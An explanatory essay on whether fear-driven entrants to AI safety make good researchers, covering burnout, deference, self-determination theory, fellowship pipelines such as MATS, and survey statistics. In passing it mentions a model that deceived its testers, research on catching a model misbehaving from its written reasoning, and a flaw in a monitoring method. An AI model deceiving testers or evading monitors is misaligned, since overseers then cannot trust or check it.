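# Do People Who Join AI Safety Out of Fear Make Good Researchers?

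## What the dispute is about and how people enter AI safety

AI safety research is technical and policy research meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, including human extinction. Some people take it up because they feel afraid of a catastrophe, which is different from only thinking one is likely. Others take it up out of curiosity about the problems. Many probably have both reasons, or a more practical one such as a good job offer. People in the field disagree about whether the reason matters once someone is doing the work.

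Critics of fear as a motive say that people who join AI safety because of it burn out more, defer more to prominent figures and judge research worse. Defenders say that urgency, the belief that a problem is grave and time is short, keeps people working when interest fades. The dispute has some practical importance because student organisers have to decide how alarming to make their pitch and training programmes have to decide whom to admit.

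### Who makes each claim

Burnout means exhaustion, detachment from work and a sense of ineffectiveness after prolonged strain. Spencer Greenberg, who founded the self-improvement site ClearerThinking.org, made the burnout claim in a June 2026 interview with Luisa Rodriguez of the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. He argued that fear readies a person for a short burst of drastic action, but that someone who stays afraid for months pushes very hard, can't keep it up, burns out, and has to stop and rest. This claim is about prolonged fear at work, which isn't quite the same as having joined out of fear. It would apply to a mathematician who came for the puzzles and got scared later, but not to someone who arrived terrified and calmed down within a year.

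The claim about deference (adopting a conclusion because of who holds it, without assessing the reasons) does concern newcomers. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about AI risk, made it in a dialogue. A newcomer is studying machine learning because other people seem to think it matters. When asked what seems fun, the newcomer gets excited about a video of an octopus, then admits to having dropped animal behaviour to make time for machine learning. Benson-Tilsen worries that urgency, their own or other people's, leads newcomers to rush into studying whatever others recommend, and that they then lose the habit of following their own interest. Benson-Tilsen thinks much of the skill of finding good problems comes from that habit.

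If frightened newcomers do turn out to defer more, deference may have caused their fear, rather than the other way around. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel suspected that people were more frightened than they needed to be partly because they deferred to highly visible thinkers like Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on AI risk. Garfinkel worried most about new members.

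Research judgment is skill at choosing questions, reading evidence and dropping lines of work that fail. Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, wrote that great research comes much more easily to people who are "viscerally interested in the problems they're tackling" and excited about doing the work. This would imply that frightened people have worse research judgment only if fear crowded out interest, and someone can be both scared and fascinated. Ngo also wrote that people who come to think of the AI safety problem as arbitrarily hard may turn against the most productive research available because they think it doesn't solve the real problem. That was a forecast about the field's culture, and Ngo didn't offer a count of people it had happened to.

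On the other side, Rodriguez told Greenberg that she found it hard to let go of the idea that fear and guilt would make her work as much as she thought she should. But when Greenberg asked her to imagine a dial for her own fear, she said she would turn it way down, though not to zero.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research made a tougher argument in reply to Anna Salamon's *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (2022). Shlegeris suggested that some people are worth hiring if they can work obsessively for 60 hours a week, but not if they work 35. Letting them try might do the most good on average, even though some will burn out and leave permanently. Shlegeris was very unsure about this. But Shlegeris accepts that driven people burn out and disputes only whether that's a reason to stop them, so all four claims could be true at once.

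### From a student group to a job

AI safety work is more varied than the talk of extinction suggests. MATS runs a large training programme in Berkeley and London, and its *Summer 2026* page lists one mentor who wants help testing whether people can catch a model misbehaving by reading its written reasoning. Another wants realistic benchmarks for defensive cybersecurity, and a third wants to clarify when humans can justifiably trust an AI system, which requires philosophy and proofs. OpenAI (2026) included ethics and privacy-preserving methods among the priorities for its own safety fellowship. People can do a lot of this work without feeling afraid or even thinking a catastrophe is likely.

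A newcomer often starts with a university group or an online course. BlueDot Impact, which runs such courses, has trained over 7,000 people since 2022, according to the reference site Longterm Wiki. The usual next step is a fellowship, a selective programme that trains newcomers under a mentor, usually for a few months. Afterwards, some fellows get a grant and work independently, some start a PhD, some take a job at an AI company, a non-profit or a government institute, and others do another fellowship. Pivotal, a fellowship with 129 alumni, lists the UK's AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind and Anthropic's own fellowship among the places its alumni have gone. Plenty of people skip a step, and the MATS fellowship doesn't require any earlier experience in AI safety.

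Nobody knows exactly how many people work in the field. Zsolt Kelly Bene looked for a census in 2026 but found none that separates stable jobs from fellowships, grants and job-hunting. The best figure Bene found was a 2025 estimate of about 1,100 full-time equivalents at organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety. The estimate leaves out people doing safety work elsewhere, and the true number may be a few thousand higher.

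The number of training places is large by comparison. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, and Bene adds roughly 300 places in non-research fellowships. Many of these programmes still accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and Pivotal puts the acceptance rate for programmes like its own at 1–5%.

Dividing one number by the other would be misleading, because the 1,100 counts posts at one time, while the fellowship places are counted per year, many are short or part-time, and one person can take up two. Even so, the figures make it hard to believe that most fellows will go straight into a permanent job. Bene also cites interviews MATS held in late 2025, in which hiring managers and funders described organisations hiring only senior people who need almost no supervision.

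Someone who leaves the field a year after a fellowship may have burned out, lost interest, or applied for twelve jobs and got none of them. A count of leavers does not distinguish between these reasons, which matters for the argument about fear.

### MATS

Much of the data on how newcomers fare comes from MATS (now short for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security). Its main programme is a full-time research fellowship of 10 to 12 weeks. The summer 2026 cohort, the largest to that point, had 120 fellows and 100 mentors, some of them at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK institute. Fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and most also see a research manager, who helps when a project gets stuck. They can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. In recent cohorts, MATS accepted roughly 80% of those who applied for one.

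MATS has been growing quickly. When it opened applications for its autumn 2026 round, it announced that it was moving to three cohorts a year that autumn and that it had 527 alumni. Its current application page lists seven tracks, including empirical research, theory, policy, biosecurity and founding new organisations.

About 2,200 people applied to the summer 2026 MATS cohort, according to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an analysis of five cohorts of applications. A language model graded a first screening test, then scored the materials of those who passed. On the empirical track, the roughly 600 people with the highest combined scores advanced to the mentors, who ranked the applicants they wanted. MATS made about 120 offers across all tracks, an acceptance rate of roughly 5.5%, and put another 63 people on a waiting list.

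MATS fellows are a small fraction of the people who want to do this work, so data about them may show a selection effect, a pattern that comes from who was admitted but can be mistaken for cause and effect. If fear spoils research judgment in many people, mentors who select for judgment would turn most of those people away, and the frightened fellows who got in would look as capable as the others. Someone who studied only fellows would wrongly conclude that fear is harmless.

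### What "good researcher" could mean

People in this dispute use "good" to mean at least four things. It can refer to whether a researcher is still in the field after five or ten years, or to the papers, tools or policy proposals they produce. It can also refer to their research judgment, which can be excellent even if they publish little. Finally, it can refer to their independence, meaning that they choose questions and reach conclusions without waiting for someone more prominent to supply them.

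Ines and Tom are two invented researchers. Ines has worked in AI safety for nine years and publishes two papers a year, all on the agenda her first mentor gave her. She kept at it for three years after other people's results had made it clear that the approach wouldn't work. Tom quit, exhausted, after thirty months and one paper. He had chosen the paper's question himself, against advice, and showed that a monitoring method several companies relied on had a flaw.

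Ines is the better researcher if the criteria are staying in the field and output, and Tom is if they are judgment and independence. Either could have joined out of dread. If Ines did, a defender of urgency can rightly point to the nine years she stayed, and a critic can rightly point to the agenda she wouldn't drop.

The four claims also don't all concern the same meaning of "good researcher." The burnout and urgency claims are mostly about whether people stay, the deference claim is about independence, and the last is about judgment. None is directly about output, which is the easiest of the four meanings to count.

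MATS mentors' ratings of their fellows don't help much in telling these qualities apart. Mentors score fellows on four dimensions, but the scores are so closely correlated that a single factor accounts for 60–70% of the variation. *MATS fellow selection* calls this a halo effect, meaning that a mentor who likes a fellow's work tends to rate everything about that fellow highly. Research groups also look for different things in applicants. Interpretability groups, which study what goes on inside a model, put a lot of weight on mathematics. Groups working on oversight and control, which try to keep models in check even if they can't be trusted, care more about software engineering and soft skills.

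### The comparison that would settle it

To answer the question properly, researchers would have to record people's reasons for joining when they join, because people tend to remember their motives in a way that fits how things turned out. They would measure dread, urgency and curiosity separately, since one person can have all three. They would start with everyone who applied or took a course, so that selection at admission doesn't hide the result. They would then follow all of these people for years, including those who leave, and score them on staying, output, judgment and independence. The people judging the work shouldn't know who had been frightened.

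Sorting people by motive would be difficult even then. In the forum thread *People working on x-risks, what emotionally motivates you?*, one person put their motivation at 5% internalised consequences, 45% intellectual curiosity and 50% status, then admitted to sort of joking.

The study would also need a lot of people. With one cohort of 120, a standard statistical test has about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25, which corresponds to about 6% of the variation in the outcome, and would probably miss anything weaker. Everything MATS knows about its applicants, including their skills and publications, accounted for between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort. It would be surprising if motive alone accounted for nearly as much. Pooling all 527 alumni would lower the detectable correlation to about 0.12.

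Nobody seems to have published a comparison of AI safety researchers who joined out of fear with those who joined for other reasons. MATS has applications, mentors' ratings, publications and an alumni survey, but *MATS fellow selection* doesn't list motive for entry among the data it names. The nearest item is a score for an applicant's theory of change, their account of how the work would reduce the risk, but a calm person and a terrified one could write the same account. Greenberg's team surveyed people working on AI, other existential risks, animal welfare and similar causes, and got between 60 and 110 answers depending on the question. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Greenberg says they asked whether the work was psychologically hard, how hard, in what way, and what had helped, but doesn't mention asking why people had joined.

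A fellowship could start collecting the missing data fairly easily by adding a few questions about motive to its application form. It would have to hide the answers from the people who decide on admission and tell applicants so, because applicants who suspect that fear counts against them will give curiosity as their motive instead.

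## Fear, urgency, guilt and curiosity as reasons for joining

A fellowship would have to decide what counts as fear before it could ask applicants why they came. People in this dispute use the word both for anxiety that keeps someone awake at night and for a calm estimate that disaster is likely, and the arguments about burnout and deference apply differently to each.

Dread here means feeling afraid of an AI catastrophe. Guilt is feeling like a bad person for working on something else or for resting. Curiosity is interest in a problem for its own sake, and ambition is wanting status, money or a successful career. A person can have several of these motives for the same afternoon's work.

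Urgency differs from fear, guilt and curiosity because it's only a belief, and someone can hold it without feeling much. A person can think AI will probably kill everyone and keep working as an accountant. To act on the belief, they also have to care about the people who would die, or feel afraid, or feel obliged. So "she joined out of urgency" means she had the belief plus some unstated motive, and much of the disagreement is about what that motive is.

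### Three distinctions

Asking people how likely they think a catastrophe is doesn't measure how frightened they are. A researcher might put the chance of a catastrophe by 2040 at 40% and still sleep well, perhaps because she is a calm person or got used to the number years ago. Someone else might put it at 1% and feel sick about it every day. Greenberg's argument about burnout doesn't apply to the first researcher, since it concerns people who stay afraid for months. But she may still feel urgency, so Benson-Tilsen's worry about newcomers rushing to study whatever others recommend might apply to her.

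Hearing a frightening message is also different from being moved by fear. Suppose a student group hosts an alarming talk and four of the thirty people there sign up for a course. They may have signed up because they were scared, because the technical problem sounded fun, or because a friend did. Schwartz and Wrzesniewski (2019), in *Reconceptualizing Intrinsic Motivation*, describe a similar mistake about incentives. If a school pays a teacher a bonus for test scores and the scores go up, the teacher wasn't necessarily working for money all along, because the bonus may have created that motive. An alarming talk could likewise frighten people who had already decided to join out of curiosity.

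The third distinction is between an entry motive, the reason a person first joined the field, and a sustaining motive, the reason they keep working in it. A student might join because she likes the mathematics of neural networks, then become frightened in her second year after reading about a model that deceived its testers. If she burns out a year later, a study that recorded only entry motives would count her as a curious person who burned out. With enough people like her, the study might find no difference between people who joined out of fear and people who joined out of curiosity, even if working in fear harmed people.

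### Yoshua Bengio's change of field

Yoshua Bengio is a computer scientist in Montreal whose work helped lay the foundations of modern AI. His own statements suggest that his reasons for changing direction were more complicated than fear for his children, though he seems a clear example of that motive.

Yoshua Bengio spent most of a career that began in 1986 looking for the principles of intelligence, work he calls "a pure pursuit of knowledge" in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which argues that people could lose control of very capable AI. He writes that he understood the argument intellectually but hadn't digested what it meant emotionally for him and his career. It moved him only years later. But when he read the draft, he still thought human-level AI was decades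 or centuries away and expected AI research to do more good than harm, so he isn't a clean example of someone who believed the danger was close and felt nothing.

When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures. Within a month or two he was impressed, and he came to expect human-level AI in 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. His concern grew gradually over the winter and spring. He writes that his 20-month-old grandchild was very present in his thoughts, that it was "truly horrible" to consider the possibilities, and that some days he wished he could brush them away. That sounds like dread, but his estimate of the danger changed over the same months, so nobody can say how much the feeling contributed to his decision to work on AI safety.

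Two years later, in the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025), Bengio said that he hadn't taken the arguments seriously until he thought about his children and grandchild, who might not have a life in 10 or 20 years. He said that "love, not fear" made him change course. He put it a bit more narrowly in *Introducing LawZero*, which announced his non-profit for AI safety research. There he wrote that what moves him is "not fear for myself but love" of his own children and all children.

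The second version is compatible with fear for the children, which is hard to separate from loving someone in danger. The fairest reading is probably that Bengio felt something like dread but sees love as the reason he acted. If a questionnaire had offered only fear and curiosity as reasons, he might have chosen neither.

Bengio's story also got neater with time. In his talk *The Catastrophic Risks of AI* (2025), he places the change in January 2023, when he was playing with ChatGPT, his new toy, while his grandson played with old ones. The 2023 essay describes a slower change, and TIME reported that after a "visceral" first reaction, he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust. These accounts can all be true, but the talk makes the change sound more sudden than the essay does.

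His feelings have since shifted again. In January 2026 he said his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year because he thought his research pointed to a technical solution (Fortune, 2026). He kept doing the work, which suggests that a person can become more hopeful without losing the motive to continue. But he is a famous professor with his own organisation, so his case is weak evidence about a frightened 22-year-old looking for a first job.

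### Interest, values and pressure

Psychologists have a well-developed way of sorting reasons like these. Self-determination theory, which Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed, separates acting from interest or from values a person endorses from acting under pressure, including pressure people put on themselves. Ryan and Deci (2020), in *Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation from a self-determination theory perspective*, set out the following types:

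- Intrinsic motivation: the person finds the activity interesting or enjoyable.
- Integrated regulation: the person values the activity, and it fits with their other values and interests.
- Identified regulation: the person thinks the activity is worthwhile, even if they don't enjoy it.
- Introjected regulation: the person wants to protect their self-esteem, or to avoid anxiety, shame or guilt over failing.
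- External regulation: the person wants a reward or wants to avoid a punishment.

Ryan and Deci call the first three autonomous and the last two controlled. They also say that most deliberate behaviour has several motives, so the types describe reasons better than they describe people.

Curiosity is intrinsic motivation. Someone who finds the experiments tedious but does them because a catastrophe would be terrible has identified regulation. Guilt is introjected almost by definition. Ambition is usually external, though it can be introjected if the person's self-respect depends on succeeding.

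Dread could go on either side. One researcher gets frightened, thinks it over, and decides he most wants to spend his career protecting people from AI. He would carry on even if the fear went away. Another works every Sunday because the panic comes back when she stops. Her motive looks introjected, although not a perfect fit, since Ryan and Deci's definition refers to anxiety over one's own failure and she is anxious about what AI might do to the world. Both could usefully ask what would happen if they felt calm for a month while their beliefs about the risk stayed the same.

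The theory predicts that he will do better than she will. The best test of that prediction in ordinary jobs is probably *Beyond Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation* (Van den Broeck, Howard and colleagues, 2021), a meta-analysis of 124 samples. It found that intrinsic motivation mattered most for employees' well-being and attitudes, but identified regulation was the better predictor of performance. Introjected regulation was associated with both good and bad outcomes. External regulation was only weakly related to employees' behavior but was associated with lower well-being.

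Employees who thought their work mattered tended to perform well, and guilt didn't have uniformly bad effects. This is some evidence against the view that good researchers must love their daily work. But these findings are correlations, and doing well at a job may also make it seem more meaningful. Performance in an ordinary job is also different from research judgment, since a conscientious employee can do excellent work on a project that should have been dropped.

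How someone describes the risk may affect a listener's motive for joining. Ryan and Deci describe research by Reeve and Jang, who observed teachers and found that students had less autonomous motivation when teachers issued directives and used words like "should" and "have to", and more when teachers acknowledged the students' perspectives. If student organisers are like teachers in this respect, one who explains the danger and lets people decide may recruit fewer people through guilt than one who tells them they have no right to do anything else, even if both talks are equally frightening. Nobody seems to have tested this on AI safety groups.

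### Do extra motives help?

Most people have more than one reason for joining, so it would be useful to know whether a second reason helps. The largest relevant study, *Multiple Types Of Motives Don't Multiply The Motivation Of West Point Cadets* (Wrzesniewski, Schwartz and colleagues, 2014), followed cadets at West Point, the US military academy, who train for four years and then owe the army five years of service. It tested whether career-minded reasons for coming strengthened or weakened the cadets' wish to serve.

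The researchers used data the academy had already collected. In their first year, cadets filled in two surveys that listed 31 reasons for attending, and they rated as many as they liked. The researchers grouped the reasons statistically and concentrated on two types. Internal motives centred on wanting to be an army officer, and instrumental motives on benefits such as getting a good job later. Pacific Standard's *Looking for a Promotion?* reports that the study covered the classes of 1997 to 2006, except 2003, when the academy had used different questions, and followed cadets for 4 to 14 years.

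MindBlog's *Motivation not improved by multiple motives* (2014) gives the number of cadets as 11,320, while Schwartz and Wrzesniewski give 10,238. The smaller number may leave out cadets with incomplete records.

Cadets with stronger internal motives were more likely to graduate and become officers, to be considered for early promotion, and to stay in the army after their five years. Instrumental motives weakened all three associations. Among cadets with very strong instrumental motives, those with the strongest internal motives had no statistically detectable advantage over those with the weakest in becoming officers, according to a description of the paper's graph on a blog about law firms (Adam Smith, Esq., 2014).

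This result calls for caution because the researchers did not assign the cadets their motives. One of the listed reasons was economic necessity, since cadets pay no tuition, and poorer cadets may have had a harder time for reasons unrelated to motivation. The researchers also acknowledge, in a passage that MindBlog quotes, that the surveys had no question designed to capture a purely internal motive. And for a cadet who came for a better civilian career, leaving after five years to start one was a success.

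The West Point study gives critics of fear little support, because fear wasn't one of the two types of motive it compared. It is mainly a warning about ambition. It also doesn't show that people have to enjoy the work. Wrzesniewski told Yale Alumni Magazine that the internally motivated cadets didn't necessarily love the work, and that some were driven by a wish to become good leaders.

It isn't obvious whether dread counts as an internal or an instrumental motive in this scheme. For Schwartz and Wrzesniewski, an internally motivated person cares about both the result and reaching it through that particular activity. A keen gardener, for example, wants a beautiful garden but wouldn't hire someone else to make it. By that test, a researcher who wants to be good at making AI safe has an internal motive, however much dread they feel. Someone who only wants to avoid a catastrophe has an instrumental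 motive, because they would be delighted if a stranger solved the problem.

That second attitude might be useful in AI safety. A person who cares only about the result has less reason to cling to a favourite research agenda, and might leave research altogether if campaigning looked more effective. That could be a good decision, but it would still count against them in the retention figures. The West Point results don't show how such people would do, because wanting a good job is a very different goal from wanting everyone to survive.

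The organisational psychologist Adam Grant got a more encouraging result from a different pair of motives. In *Does Intrinsic Motivation Fuel the Prosocial Fire?* (2008), he tested whether wanting to help others predicts persistence better when people also enjoy the work. Among 58 firefighters, the desire to help was more strongly associated with overtime in those who also enjoyed the job. In a second study, of 140 fundraising callers, those who scored high on both motives raised more money a month later, largely by making more calls.

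These samples are small. With 58 people, a standard test has about an 80% chance of detecting a simple correlation of 0.36, and showing that one motive changes the effect of another usually takes more people. The outcomes are also much easier to count than good research. Making more calls raises more money, but running more experiments doesn't help much if they answer the wrong question.

The two papers can both be right, because they studied different mixtures of motives. Grant looked at enjoyment combined with wanting to help, while the West Point researchers looked at wanting to serve combined with wanting a good career. If the pattern carries over to AI safety, which is a guess, someone who is both fascinated by the problems and worried for other people has a promising combination of motives. Adding a strong wish for a prestigious job might make it worse. Neither paper covers people who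 are both fascinated and panicking.

### Five answers on a forum

In a forum thread about what motivates people who work on AI safety and other existential risks, someone half-jokingly split their motivation into percentages, with half going to status. The thread drew only five answers, at least one from someone who didn't work directly on those risks, so it can't show how common any motive is and is more useful as a trial run of the question.

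The person who asked suggested curiosity, social motives such as status, and "deeply internalized consequences." The last option covered both harnessing a fear of death and deeply wanting a good future, so a frightened student and a hopeful one could both have picked it.

The respondent with the percentages then gave a more serious answer, which depended on the time scale. In the grand scheme, they tell themselves that the research is important. Day to day, they work because they've decided to. Every so often they become very unmotivated, and then they think about what is at stake, which got 5% in the joke, and about the fact that people they respect say the research is important. Deference can therefore help people stay motivated after they join, as well as lead them to join.

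Another respondent said they were about a quarter of the way to being emotionally driven to prevent the worst AI failures, and wanted to get further. They expected stronger feelings to improve their focus and weaken social motives they didn't fully endorse. So far, they hadn't found the feelings overwhelming. Their motivation is close to what Ryan and Deci mean by an endorsed value, even though they were deliberately trying to feel it more strongly.

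The clearest fear in the thread came from a respondent who was afraid for their own future. They worried about risks of astronomical suffering, thought there was some chance of an afterlife in which they would suffer too, and called their concern a form of self-interest. Bengio, by contrast, says he isn't moved by fear for himself. A survey that asked only "how afraid are you?" would not capture this difference.

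### What a survey would have to ask

A usable survey would begin with an open question about why the person joined, before offering any categories, so that someone like Bengio could answer "love". Separate questions would then cover belief (how likely the person thinks a catastrophe is, and how soon) and feeling (how often in the past month they felt afraid because of it). People who report fear would also say whom they fear for and what they did differently because of it.

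For the motives themselves, separate ratings would work better than percentages. If the shares have to add up to 100, a person who becomes more frightened must report less of something else, even if they're as curious as ever. The West Point surveys avoided this by letting cadets rate every reason. Applicants to a fellowship could rate how far they agree with statements like these:

- I would want to work on these problems even if I learned that AI posed no serious danger.
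- I would feel guilty if I worked on something else.
- If I stopped feeling afraid but still believed the risk was high, I would keep doing this work.
- When I take a day off, I get more frightened.
- I would do this work even if nobody ever found out that I had done it.

The third and fourth statements are meant to separate the two kinds of dread, and the last is a rough check on ambition. The survey would also have to ask what people had read or heard before they joined, and record those answers separately from their motives. Fellows would answer the same questions every year, even after leaving, because asking only once wouldn't show whether people who joined out of curiosity later became frightened, or whether those who joined out of fear calmed down.

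Measuring these motives would not sort people into tidy groups. If 15% of a 120-person cohort were high in dread and low in curiosity, that would be 18 people, too few to say much about who burns out. Researchers would do better to score each motive on a scale and analyze the whole cohort. They could then check whether dread predicts anything after accounting for curiosity, which is closer to what the critics and defenders disagree about.

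## Burnout

Critics of fear as a motive predict burnout more confidently than any other effect. The survey data that exist show a lot of strain among people who work on AI safety and similar problems, but it is much less clear whether dread causes it.

### What counts as burnout

A researcher who works fourteen-hour days before a deadline and feels fine after a week off was just tired. If she still can't care whether the experiment works after the week off, and suspects her research was never any good, that looks like burnout.

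Depression usually affects more of a person's life than burnout does. A depressed researcher may stop enjoying friends and food as well as work. Someone with generalised anxiety disorder worries for months about many things and can't easily stop, but may stay very engaged in the work. The conditions overlap. Naumann, Matyjek and colleagues (2022), in *Doctoral researchers' mental health and PhD training satisfaction*, surveyed 222 doctoral researchers in Berlin and found higher burnout scores among those with a diagnosed mental disorder.

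Dread is closer to anxiety than to burnout. Someone can fear AI every day without being exhausted or detached, and a colleague who never thinks about extinction can burn out under a bad manager. So critics who say that fear leads to burnout have to explain how.

### Greenberg's survey

The most relevant figures come from the survey by Greenberg's team. Rodriguez puts the sample at about 80. Most respondents were between 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years. Not all of them worked on AI, and Greenberg gave no separate figures for those who did. Nobody seems to have published the results split by people's reasons for joining.

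Respondents chose the psychological challenges they faced from a list, and the median person chose six. Greenberg reported in the 80,000 Hours interview that 68% had trouble switching off from work, 60% had imposter syndrome, 59% had some experience of burnout, 56% felt guilt, and 54% felt anxiety or worry about their work. Loneliness (32%), depression or hopelessness (29%), relationship difficulties (28%) and fear of death (22%) were less common. Just over half (52%) said the challenges hurt their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. But very few seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder.

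The 59% who ticked burnout could include people who had a few bad months three years earlier but weren't burned out when they answered. Greenberg notes that people also use the word for anything from a loss of motivation to being too stressed to function. A list also prompts people to report things they wouldn't have brought up themselves. When Greenberg's team asked an open question about challenges, only 9% mentioned fear of death, while 22% ticked it on the list. The burnout figure would probably also have been lower if people had answered in their own words.

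It's also hard to know who chose to answer. A survey about psychological difficulties may attract people who have them, which would raise the figures, but people who burned out so badly that they left the field probably didn't take part, which would lower them.

The 54% who reported anxiety around work could have been anxious about human extinction or about a grant application. Rodriguez told Greenberg that fear supplied a lot of her own motivation, and her examples were fear of disappointing people and fear of their judgment. Citing the 54% as evidence of what fear of AI does to people assumes that most of their anxiety was about AI.

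### The argument from dread

The case that people who joined out of fear burn out more seems to need three premises:

1. Dread keeps the body's threat response active.
2. A threat response that stays active for months exhausts people.
3. People who joined out of fear feel more dread than their colleagues once they are doing the work.

Dread seems to keep the threat response active in some people. Therapists who treat people working on existential risks told Rodriguez about clients who are in a constant low-grade state of emergency, monitor the news compulsively, and feel they can't slow down.

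Greenberg has a plausible account of why this doesn't wear off. A friend of his is terrified of flying but flies regularly, which ought to cure him. But he checks the weather obsessively before each flight, and cancels or travels another way if it looks doubtful. So he learns only that flying is safe for people who check the weather obsessively. A researcher who reads about every new model the hour it comes out may be doing the same thing. When the day passes without a catastrophe, she feels she was right to keep watch.

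Greenberg also points out that strong emotions come in waves. A few days after a death in the family, a grieving person can eat breakfast without thinking about the death, then feel overwhelmed that afternoon. If dread behaves like grief, a frightened researcher could have long calm stretches. The premise is probably true of people who keep renewing their fear, but not of many others who are sometimes afraid.

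The evidence from AI safety that months of feeling threatened exhaust people is limited, though the idea is plausible. Greenberg says that constant vigilance harms body and mind and can disturb digestion. Rodriguez spoke to a couple of therapists, who said that chronic stress turns into burnout as people stay longer in this work, often through cycles of sprinting and crashing. But that is a very small sample, and people who cope well have less reason to see a therapist.

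Greenberg mentions people who expected nuclear war in the early 1960s, and his grandfather, who feared that the Nazis would take over the world and went to fight them. He thinks some people in such situations functioned well, while fear disabled others. This suggests that living with a serious threat doesn't always lead to exhaustion.

The larger studies are about pressure at work rather than fear. The mixed results for guilt in the meta-analysis by Van den Broeck and colleagues give some support to the claim that dread is harmful when it works like guilt and a person can't rest without feeling bad. They give much less support to the claim that a frightened person who has decided she wants to do this work will burn out faster than a calm one. The meta-analysis also linked working for rewards to lower well-being, but that isn't the same as burnout.

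The weakest premise is that people who joined out of fear stay more frightened than others. People's feelings change after they join, and some who arrive excited become frightened later. Rodriguez felt a high when she first came to believe in these risks, because she thought she had learned something important and true, and the ideas interested her the way good science fiction does. The therapists told her that this was common, and that constant alarm could follow.

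Others are frightened when they join but become calmer. Some of Greenberg's respondents said their anxiety fell once they started working on the problem, because doing even something small was more bearable than passive dread. A couple complained that the question about how hard the work had been on their mental health didn't let them answer that it had helped. Greenberg compares this improvement to behavioural activation, a treatment for depression in which patients resume activities they used to value without waiting until they feel like it, and usually enjoy them more than they predicted.

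He didn't say how many respondents felt this relief, and people who felt none may have left. But if both changes are common, someone's reason for joining may be a poor predictor of how frightened they are two years later.

People who join out of fear probably stay somewhat different from other entrants because of temperament. Greenberg describes himself as a lifelong worrier, and worriers are presumably more likely than other people to join out of fear. But worriers may also do worse in any demanding job, which is a problem for the critics' argument. In the Berlin sample, 49% of those who had a psychiatric diagnosis before starting their PhD got an additional one afterwards, compared with 13% of those without an earlier diagnosis. If AI safety attracts more people who are already vulnerable, this selection effect might make the frightened entrants burn out more even if fear of AI did them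 no harm.

### How much could 80 people show?

Suppose Greenberg's team had asked about entry motives, and 40 of the 80 respondents had joined out of fear and 40 out of curiosity. If burnout were near 59% in both groups, the standard error of the difference would be the square root of 2 × 0.59 × 0.41 / 40, or about 0.11. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about 22 percentage points.

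If 27 of the frightened people and 20 of the curious ones reported burnout, the gap would be 17.5 percentage points, but the data would be compatible with anything from a gap of about 39 points to a gap of 4 points in the opposite direction.

Assuming an even split is also generous, because the margin of error would grow to about 30 points if only 12 of the 80 had joined mainly out of fear. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 10 points, researchers would need roughly 380 people in each group, or about 760 in total. The best count Bene found for the whole field was around 1,100 full-time posts. A survey of 80 people could detect a very large effect of fear, but would probably miss a smaller one that still mattered.

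### Short contracts and poor management

The main rival explanation is that people in AI safety burn out for the same reasons as people elsewhere. Their jobs are short and insecure, they compete for the next one, and some have bad managers.

Bene links burnout to insecurity. Among 647 alumni of nine AI safety and governance fellowships, 21.5% had done more than one such fellowship, and 11.1% did another one afterwards. MATS followed up 18 fellows five months after their funded extensions ended. A third were doing independent research, 22% were in PhD programmes, about 17% worked at established organisations and 17% were unemployed. The sample is tiny, but only about three of the 18 had what most people would call a settled job. Someone who has to apply for a fellowship, an extension, a grant and a job within two years has good reasons to feel anxious and have trouble switching off, even if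 they think AI will turn out fine.

*What happens after we bring people into AI safety*, an August 2026 essay, adds some evidence about management from a summer residency at Constellation, an office where people from many AI safety organisations work. It reports a fair amount of burnout there. Several residents were surprised by how badly the more senior people they worked with communicated. Expectations were unclear, and non-urgent tasks got dropped. Some senior people were very effective in a crisis but unreliable at following through on ordinary work.

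"Do People Who Join AI Safety Out of Fear Make Good Researchers?" suggests that a field built around high stakes rewards people for mobilising in emergencies and undervalues routine management. If so, urgency could burn out people who don't share it. For example, a calm junior researcher who loves the mathematics could spend weeks confused about what her manager wants because the manager thinks clear instructions can wait until after the emergency. Comparing frightened researchers with curious ones would miss this effect if both had the same manager.

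The essay also reports a different idea from a senior programme manager, who thinks burnout can be high even among people who don't work the longest hours, because the moral stakes make it hard to disengage. Someone who believes their work reduces the risk of extinction always has another reason to keep going. This requires a sense of urgency but not dread, so a person could feel quite calm about AI and still be unable to justify a weekend off.

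The social setting makes burnout worse. In the San Francisco Bay Area, someone can work, eat lunch, live and go to parties with people who all talk about AI. This would wear out some people whatever their reason for joining, though a frightened person probably needs a break from it more.

### Is academia just as bad?

One way to test the rival explanation is to look at people with insecure research jobs but no particular reason to fear extinction. Bene compared Greenberg's results with studies of early-career academics, found with help from a language model. The table gives five of the comparisons.

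| Challenge | Greenberg's respondents | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Imposter syndrome | 60% ticked it | 42% of 302 Australian PhD students had frequent imposter thoughts (Bene) |
| Anxiety | 54% ticked anxiety or worry | 17% of PhD students had clinically significant symptoms (Satinsky and colleagues) |
| Depression | 29% ticked depression or hopelessness | 24% of PhD students had clinically significant symptoms (Satinsky and colleagues) |
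| Loneliness | 32% ticked loneliness or isolation | 24% of Berlin doctoral researchers were severely or very severely lonely (Naumann and colleagues) |
| Leaving | 45% had considered cutting back or leaving | 51% of postdocs had considered leaving over work-related mental health concerns (Bene) |

The comparison looks rougher in the original studies than in the table. Satinsky, Kimura and colleagues (2021) pooled 16 studies of depression, covering 23,469 PhD students, and nine studies of anxiety in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of depression, anxiety, and suicidal ideation*. The share of students with depression ranged from 10% to 47% across the studies. They note that screening questionnaires pick up about twice as many cases of depression as clinical interviews.

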